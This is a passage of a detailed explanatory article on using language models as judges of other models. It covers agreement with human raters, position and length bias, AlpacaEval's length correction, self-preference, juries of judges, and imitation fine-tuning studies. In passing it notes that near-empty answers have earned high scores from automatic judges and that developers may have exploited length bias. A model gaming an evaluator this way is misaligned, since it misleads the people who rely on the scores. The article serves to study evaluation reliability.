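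The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other three systems. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Averaged over five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. Across the five criteria there are 30 pairs of systems to order, and these averages correspond to 22 pairs in the same order as the physicians for Gemini, 19 for Claude and 12 for GPT-5.5. Combining the judges gave −0.07, so the panel agreed with the physicians less than Gemini alone did.

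Four systems are too few for a precise correlation, and the physicians often disagreed with each other. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Both are good reasons to be cautious about the size of OpenEvidence's win. They matter less for comparing the LLM judges with the physicians, since both groups saw the same answers.

Other recent comparisons are more favorable. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. Stronger judges did better; the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five people compare each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of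 the time. With only ten pairs, the margin of error puts GPT-5.5's figure between 54% and 80%, so its apparent lead could easily be chance.

A judge can also correlate better with people by exaggerating the differences between models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, found that DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated better with human scores than people's scores did with each other. The model had overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, which strengthened the correlation but made its scores less like a person's. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank models, but much weaker evidence that it can measure how far apart they are.

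Human agreement varies so much between tasks that no single figure works as a target for LLM judges. In *GDPval* (2025), experts spent over an hour on each comparison of professional work. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts who scored conversations about conflict resolution and project management, even after several rounds of training. The LLM judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

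Researchers still use MT-Bench's 2023 agreement figures. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests chatbots that offer emotional support, uses 63% and 81% as its reference points. Those percentages came from graduate students comparing six early chat models on questions about topics such as math, coding and travel writing. For emotional support, a more useful reference would be how often two people agree on the conversations the LLM judge grades.

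## Order, length and self-preference: the judge's biases and their corrections

A judge's random mistakes roughly cancel out over many questions, but its biases don't. If a judge tends to favor the first answer, the longer answer or its own, more questions only make a wrong ranking look more certain. By June 2023, researchers had reported signs of all three tendencies in GPT-4.

### Swapping the answers

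Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice, with some randomness, and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer | Unusable output |
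| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude-v1's order bias came partly from the label "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 56.2% of the time, and most of its remaining bias was toward the second answer. GPT-4's results hardly changed.

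This test was deliberately hard, and many of the pairs probably deserved a tie, so an inconsistent verdict may have done little harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic comparison in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. Using LMSYS's own prompt and the 80 questions from Vicuna's announcement, they had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge Vicuna-13B against two opponents, with each pair of answers shown in both orders.

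| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna lost almost every comparison with ChatGPT when the answers were in one order and won 66 of 80 when they were in the other. Order affected GPT-4's judgments much less, but the result still swung by 27.5 points, more than twice the 11-point margin of error from using only 80 questions. LMSYS's prompt already instructed the judge not to let the order affect its judgment.

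Swapping the order of the answers rarely changed GPT-4's verdict on Vicuna and Alpaca, where one model was clearly better. Wang, Li and colleagues found that its verdicts were fairly stable when its scores for the two answers differed by three points or more, and often changed when they differed by one or less. Position bias is therefore worst for models of similar quality, where GPT-4 also agrees least with people.

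The direction of the bias also varies. ChatGPT favored the second answer in this study, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favored the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. The prompts probably explain the difference, since LMSYS's original prompt required scores before an explanation and the MT-Bench prompt required the explanation first. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from every later result.

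### What it costs to correct for order

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. This rule doubles the number of calls to the judge, but researchers still use it. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes 1,000 calls for 500 comparisons of chatbot replies, with every conflict recorded as a tie.

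The ties also make the win rate less precise. If the rule were applied to GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna and ChatGPT, 37 of the 80 questions would become ties. At most 43 would have a winner, and the margin of error for the win rate on those questions would grow from 11 points to 15.

Putting the answers in random order requires no extra computation. Over many questions, each model comes first about half the time, so neither gains an advantage from the order, though individual verdicts remain unreliable. This works well for a test with hundreds of questions but is risky for one with 20.

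A third approach keeps more information by combining the judge's probabilities from both orders. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used it with a language model that looked for things such as harmful stereotypes in pairs of chatbot answers. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 70% chance of being better when X comes first, with 20% for Y and 10% for a tie. After the swap, it gives X 30%, Y 60% and a tie 10%. The method takes the smaller probability for each outcome, which is 30% for X, 20% for Y and 10% for a tie, and rescales them to add up to 100%. X gets 50%, Y 33% and a tie 17%. The stricter rule would record only a tie and lose the judge's slight lean toward X.

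Wang, Li and colleagues measured how much several remedies improved GPT-4's accuracy. Three of them judged the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers, and they counted how often GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict.

| Method | Match with the human majority | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, scores first | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation first, average of six attempts | 60.9% | $6.38 |
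| GPT-4, explanation first, three attempts in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| As above, with people judging the most disputed fifth | 73.8% | $23.10 |
| One person (average of three) | 71.7% | $30.00 |

Asking for the explanation first is an easy improvement, since an explanation written after the scores can't influence them. Using both orders beat six attempts without systematic swapping by only 1.6 points, or about one question. The single-order methods already used random orders, which suggests that swapping adds little accuracy beyond what extra attempts provide. Swapping mainly ensures that neither model gets an advantage from the order.

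To find the disputed questions, the researchers looked at the six verdicts on each one and computed their entropy,

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of verdicts that were wins, ties or losses. Six identical verdicts give 0, and three wins with three losses give about 0.69. People then judged the 16 questions with the highest values. The resulting 73.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the human verdicts that replaced GPT-4's appear to be the same ones used to score it. On that assumption, replacing a random fifth of the verdicts would already have raised the match from 62.5% to about 70%. Choosing the disputed questions added the other 3.8 points, which is still useful.

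Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three sample judgments in GPT-4's prompt. This raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They didn't adopt it, partly because greater consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Longer answers

Length bias is a tendency to favor longer answers whatever their quality. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten.

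GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the answers were identical, so the padding caused these preferences. With so few cases, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also covers only blatant repetition, which is easier to recognize as padding than the loosely relevant extra paragraphs that chat models often write.

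Wang, Ivison and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-4's win rates for the models they had fine-tuned on different datasets. They built a dummy judge that picks the answer with more unique tokens, whatever the question. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but a straight line relating the two accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates (R² = 0.91).

This result doesn't mean GPT-4 was only counting tokens, and the researchers don't think it was. The result concerns averages for whole models, and the models in this set that wrote more had often learned from better examples. Any sensible judge would therefore have favored the models with higher token counts fairly often. Repeating a sentence also doesn't raise the count, so the count partly reflects how much material an answer covers.

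A smaller result in the same paper is more worrying, because relying on GPT-4 would have led someone to choose the model that failed more often. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT-written answers a win rate of 48.6% against text-davinci-003, compared with 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-made datasets. But when Wang, Ivison and colleagues had people decide whether each answer was acceptable on its own, the larger model did better. Length may not be the only reason GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed.

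### AlpacaEval and its length correction

The 805 instructions in that test come from AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford assembled from five older sets, including Vicuna's 80 questions. The judge receives the tested model's answer and the fixed opponent's in random order. The opponent was text-davinci-003 at first and later GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that also became the judge. In the later version of the test, the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, so a 70% chance that the tested model's answer is better counts as 0.7 of a win. The win rate is the average over all 805 instructions.

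Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model could raise this score just by answering in more detail. When they instructed GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, its answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they instructed the same model to be as concise as possible, its win rate was 22.9%.

Their correction uses logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the sum into a probability. For model m, opponent b and question x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers m is

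P = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ],

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The model term, θₘ − θ_b, represents how much better m is than b in general. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ represents how strongly length influences the judge when it compares these two models. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. In the question term, γₓ is the difficulty of the question, and ψₘ − ψ_b accounts for any difference in how well the two models handle hard questions.

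Once the regression has estimated these numbers from the judge's past verdicts, the researchers set ΔL to zero. The length term disappears, and the average of the remaining predictions is the length-controlled win rate:

100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ].

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model's own term is 0.2, and its question term on one question is −0.3. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and φ is 0.8, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The three terms sum to 0.51, which gives the model a 62% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1 and the chance drops to 47.5%.

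The correction made instructions about length matter much less, though not equally for every model:

| Model | Concise: raw win rate | Concise: length-controlled | Ordinary: raw win rate | Ordinary: length-controlled | Detailed: raw win rate | Detailed: length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
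| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The length correction also changed the ranking. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4's June 2023 version. The Snorkel model's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the two models were practically tied, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The gain is small, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. Averaging separate win rates for longer and shorter answers gave 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96.

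Length control doesn't make a test safe from manipulation, and answers with practically no content have earned high scores from automatic judges.

### Useful detail and padding

It isn't obvious that a judge should ignore length. AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for it because the human raters in its data showed a similar preference for longer answers. If a judge is supposed to predict which answer people will choose, it should favor detail too. Longer answers can also be better, as when a recipe includes the oven temperature.

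Length becomes a worse sign of quality once developers optimize for the score. The models that fell furthest in the ranking after the correction for length were openly available and trained with RLHF or similar methods. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the bias, although the models may have learned to write long answers for other reasons.

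The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model adds a worked example to every answer, its answers become both longer and more helpful, and setting ΔL to zero can remove some of the credit for the helpfulness along with the credit for the length. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, by contrast, still won only 41.9% of the time after the correction, either because they left out something important or because the correction was too weak.

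Length control therefore estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This estimate is useful for comparing models, since one line in a prompt can change how much they write. It is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot, who will read the answers at their actual length.

Length-controlled win rates match Chatbot Arena more closely than raw ones, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the voters did. The voters may also have favored longer answers, and the site's operators later developed a style correction for their votes. I would not trust either win rate alone, and a large gap between the two is a reason to read some of the answers.

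### GPT-4's rating of itself

In the Guanaco study, GPT-4 had an Elo rating of 1348 when GPT-4 was the judge and 1176 when crowd workers were. Guanaco-65B's rating was almost the same with either judge. Based on these ratings, GPT-4 would be expected to beat Guanaco-65B 87% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge and 71% of the time with human judges.

This looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of closely related models. But GPT-4 may have been right, since it was the strongest model in the study and crowd workers may have missed errors in the other models' answers. Careless human votes would also shrink the gap between models. If people voted at random in 40% of comparisons, a model that gave the better answer 87% of the time would win only about 72%. GPT-4 may also have favored a style it happens to use itself, such as long, orderly answers.

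Zheng and colleagues had similar trouble interpreting their MT-Bench results. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. They concluded that they couldn't establish a bias. They wanted to rewrite one model's answers in another's style, but saw no easy way to do that without changing the quality.

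Another approach is to compare several LLM judges. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had three models judge AlpacaEval answers against GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
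| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself almost 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. It also scored each of the other three models higher, by about 7 points on average, so roughly 6 points look like self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. A bias of this size matters when models are closely matched, but it won't put a weak model first.

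### Separating bias from quality

Later studies tried to measure how good the answers really were. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and "gold" judgments from other sources, so a model that writes excellent answers and scores them highly shows no bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, so their preference for their own answers was more often justified. But when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

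Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this kind of test. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it difficult, so it may also have trouble judging other answers to it. If the model is guessing, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, even without favoritism.

They therefore added a control. For a question where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The same judge then compared each of the two with the reference. Self-preference is the difference:

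bias = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the other model's worse answer).

These are some of the results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AlpacaEval instructions. Three other language models judged which answers were worse.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Picked its own worse answer | Bias after subtracting the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
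| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

In the uncorrected figures, the smallest model appears the most biased. After the correction, it has no measurable bias, and its 49.8% looks like guessing. Among the larger models, the bias grows with size, which fits the earlier finding about strong models that are wrong. Across nine datasets and 16 models, about half of the self-preference results from earlier methods lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps.

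The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a reference without being equally bad, and because three language models may share preferences that people don't. It is still a much better test than comparing the Elo rating based on GPT-4's judgments with the one based on crowd workers' judgments.

### Self-preference in the judges of 2026

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in their daily work, then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names removed and the answers in random order.

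The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the judge:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge.

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Every judge ranks a better answer higher, so the answer's quality has little effect on the difference.

All eight judges, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. A model that moves up 1.22 places beats 1.22 more of its seven competitors, which raises its win rate by about 17 percentage points. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, or 8 to 9 percentage points. These effects are large when comparing leading models, which often differ by less.

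The bias appeared even when the judges weren't told who had written an answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, it fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A likely explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it would also rate highly. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Ansari and colleagues cite, found that LLM judges give text higher scores than people do when the text is predictable to the judge, as a model's own text naturally is.

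The study has no human rankings, so it can't show which judge was right about a particular answer. The other judges include a model from the same company, so if related models favor each other, the true bias is larger than 1.22 places.

### Panels of judges

One way to reduce self-preference is to use judges from several companies. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used three small models as judges: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged separately. The researchers then took a vote if the models were judging whether an answer was correct, and averaged the scores if they were rating how good it was.

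On 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of models matched the public ranking better than GPT-4's did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 against 0.67. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranked it fourth. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

It is less clear why the panel won. Each of its members also beat GPT-4 on its own, with values from 0.68 to 0.73, so GPT-4 was an unusually weak judge here. On one set of factual questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement with human raters from a kappa of 0.63 to 0.73, which closed most of the gap with the panel's 0.76. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, whose model was on the panel, though they used human verdicts and public votes as the standard.

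A panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges raises its own model's win rate by 15 points and the other two are neutral, the model's average win rate still rises by 5 points, an advantage that companies with no model on the panel don't get.

One malfunctioning judge can also pull the average far from the truth, a weakness *RoPoLL* (2026) analyzes mathematically. If two judges give an answer 7 out of 10 and a third wrongly gives it 1, the average is 5, while the median is still 7. A median doesn't help when most of the judges make the same mistake. Adding judges can also make the result worse. In Feng and colleagues' study, three leading models together agreed with physicians less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did alone.

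### Judges trained to ignore order and length

Developers can also try to train the biases out of a judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. They first trained it on example judgments with explicit criteria. They then changed the order, length or formatting of answers without changing their meaning, and trained the model to prefer verdicts unaffected by these changes. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the same verdict whether it scored answers separately or compared them directly.

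Training raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts on one test from 69.6% to 76.8%, above the 72.8% of a general model nine times as large. The second stage, which was meant to remove the biases, accounted for little of this, as agreement was 75.7% without it. The two ways of judging gave consistent results 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. Yang, Feng and colleagues don't report separate figures for order and length, so it is hard to know how much of either bias the training removed.

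For current judges, there is much less evidence on order and length than on self-preference. Some researchers in 2026 pay for twice as many calls so that they can judge each pair in both orders. They evidently don't trust their judges to ignore the order, but this doesn't show how large the effect is. On length, Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on medical answers by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which some LLM judges gave long answers high scores even after the researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions.

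## What imitating ChatGPT transfers and what raters miss

Swapping the order of answers or correcting for their length can bring an LLM judge closer to human raters, but that doesn't help if the raters make the same mistake. Koala's developers and a colleague found signs of such a shared mistake in May 2023, when they tested how much models like Koala had learned from ChatGPT.

### The False Promise experiments

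In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The team varied the data and the base model separately to see which improved the result.

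Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, covered whatever people asked ChatGPT. It combined about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an earlier research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests varied widely, and even the most similar pairs had an average BLEU score of only 8%, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset.

Another dataset covered a single skill, answering short factual questions such as when the first Harry Potter movie came out. The researchers took ten questions with their answers from Natural Questions, a test of this skill, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones. This gave them 6,000 new examples, with answers of a few words each.

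For the human ratings, 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts, using the procedure LMSYS had used to evaluate Vicuna. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably. They tested coding separately with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs that must pass automatic tests, and also tested the models on MMLU and Natural Questions.

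The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a surprisingly good result for models of this size. Because the figure includes ties, it doesn't mean that ChatGPT lost most of the comparisons. The ratings soon stopped improving with training on more ChatGPT conversations, but kept improving with larger base models.

More imitation data brought little or no improvement on the benchmarks, and some scores fell below the base model's. The contrast between the two datasets is clearest on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

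| Base model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ShareGPT-Mix | Fine-tuned on similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

LLaMA-13B started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation increased the gap to 16 points, and targeted imitation reduced it to 4. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill from ChatGPT is feasible, but that matching ChatGPT in all skills would take an enormous and far more diverse dataset, or a better base model.

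These scores depend on the form of an answer as well as on what the model knows. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the key, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences, as ChatGPT does, can know the answer and still get no credit. Form probably also explains much of the gain from targeted training, because six thousand trivia answers can't cover many of the facts in the test, but they do teach a model to give a name or a date and stop. Solved examples in the prompt would have reduced this problem, but the paper reports three of them in one place and zero in another. The drop from 20 to 15 therefore doesn't mean that LLaMA forgot a quarter of what it knew.

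### Lists, summaries and an authoritative tone

The researchers also measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. To set an upper limit on the similarity to expect, they asked ChatGPT each question twice and compared the two answers.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 80 million | After 150 million | ChatGPT's second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
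| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

By 150 million tokens, the model's use of lists matched ChatGPT's almost as well as ChatGPT matched itself. It had picked up the authoritative tone by 20 million tokens. Most of the other changes had also happened by then, which fits the early plateau in the human ratings.

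One question about training models by reinforcement learning shows what this style can hide. A user asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. REINFORCE adjusts the model according to the total reward from each attempt, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates of how good a situation is make the adjustments less noisy.

ChatGPT explained the difference between actor-critic methods and REINFORCE mostly correctly. The imitation model replied that actor-critic methods use one critic, whereas REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action". REINFORCE has no critic, and the researchers marked the whole answer as inaccurate. Both answers gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, in that order. A reader who didn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

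### The same mistake by people and GPT-4

Like the crowd workers' ratings, GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat as the amount of imitation data grew, but rose with the size of the base model. GPT-4 chose ChatGPT's answers slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

GPT-4 succeeded by the usual standard for an LLM judge, since it reproduced the human result at a much lower cost. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged this but warned that GPT-4 may also reproduce human biases. An agreement rate can't reveal a mistake that the human raters and GPT-4 both make. If a confident but wrong answer persuades both a graduate student and GPT-4, their shared mistake counts as agreement and makes GPT-4 look more reliable.

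The researchers didn't report checking the facts in all 255 pairs of answers, so nobody knows how many of the imitation models' wins and ties were undeserved. Some surely were deserved, because a 13-billion-parameter model can write a good product description or list of party ideas. The benchmarks also tested coding, which the crowd workers never saw. The ratings were a poor guide to what the models knew, but they may still have accurately shown which answers people liked. The researchers recommended using domain experts and harder prompts in future comparisons.

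Imitation also passed on some of ChatGPT's caution, which is more useful than its tone. Models trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic text because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a larger effect on ToxiGen, a test that prompts models to write hateful text about various groups. LLaMA-13B's output was toxic 82.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 2.5% after training on ShareGPT conversations, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT itself. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic.

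### The conflict over benchmark scores

A few weeks later, Zheng and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result on MMLU, where scores rose as they trained on more ShareGPT data. Both groups started from the same LLaMA models and put five solved questions in the prompt, so the base model and test format don't explain the difference, but their training differed considerably.

| | Models trained on ShareGPT-Mix | Vicuna |
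| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the data | ShareGPT (about 50,000 conversations) and two other collections | ShareGPT (125,000 conversations) |
| Tokens | up to 150 million | 370 million |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Sequences per adjustment | 32 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.002, scaled to each parameter | 0.00002 |
| Effect on MMLU | no improvement | up 12 points (7B) and 5 points (13B) |

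Vicuna was trained on about 1.1 billion tokens over three passes, more than seven times as many as the largest ShareGPT-Mix run. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because Alpaca-7B gained almost 5 points on MMLU from only 4.4 million tokens.

Gudibande and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002, a hundred times Vicuna's 0.00002, but the training steps may have been similar in size. Gudibande and colleagues scaled each adjustment to the size of the parameter. If the steps were proportional to the parameters, a parameter of 0.01 would move by about 0.002 × 0.01, or 0.00002, which matches Vicuna's setting. Larger parameters would move further and smaller ones less.

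The learning rate also rose from zero over the first 1,000 adjustments. If every block held the full 2,048 tokens, the longest run, at 150 million tokens, had about 2,300 adjustments, so the rate was still rising for over 40% of it. A 20-million-token run would have ended after about 300 adjustments, with the rate at less than a third of its peak. If all the runs used this schedule, those with more data also had higher learning rates, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

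Vicuna's data also included answers from GPT-4, which make better training data than the standard ChatGPT model's. Neither paper tests these differences one at a time, so the conflict remains unexplained. Training on one group's data with the other's settings would be a good first test.

A separate experiment favors Zheng and colleagues. Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on their ShareGPT-trained LLaMA-13B.

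| Test | LLaMA-13B | After ShareGPT data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 |

The math result is the most convincing because the fine-tuned model solved almost twice as many problems as the base model, even though the prompt already gave the base model eight worked solutions as examples of good answers. The MMLU prompts had no solved questions, so some of the gain there may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

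TyDiQA, the only benchmark where the score fell, rewards short answers, as Natural Questions does. But its prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a lack of factual knowledge can't explain the 13-point drop. The researchers suspect the model lost some ability in other languages, though a wordier style could also have caused the drop. The studies consistently show that ShareGPT data can hurt a model on short factual answers, but their results differ on whether it improves anything else.

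Wang, Ivison and colleagues replied to the False Promise paper. They agreed that existing imitation data hadn't brought open models close to ChatGPT, but argued that imitation data could produce large improvements if it covered a wide enough range of skills. Given their math results, the claim that imitation models learn only style is too strong.

They agreed that the base model is important. They fine-tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data and averaged each model's results on six tests, one of which was judged by GPT-4.

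| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

Replacing LLaMA with Llama 2 raised the average by more than 7 points without any change to the fine-tuning data.

### A thousand examples, or three

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, it shouldn't need much data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA*, published the same month as the False Promise paper. They fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Most came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote many of the others themselves. People rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

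LIMA learned to behave like a chat model almost entirely from human writing, so the style that people like doesn't have to come from ChatGPT. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Their human ratings support the claim about format, but are weak evidence that LIMA knew nearly as much as GPT-4, because the raters, like the crowd workers behind the 70% figure, could have missed factual errors.

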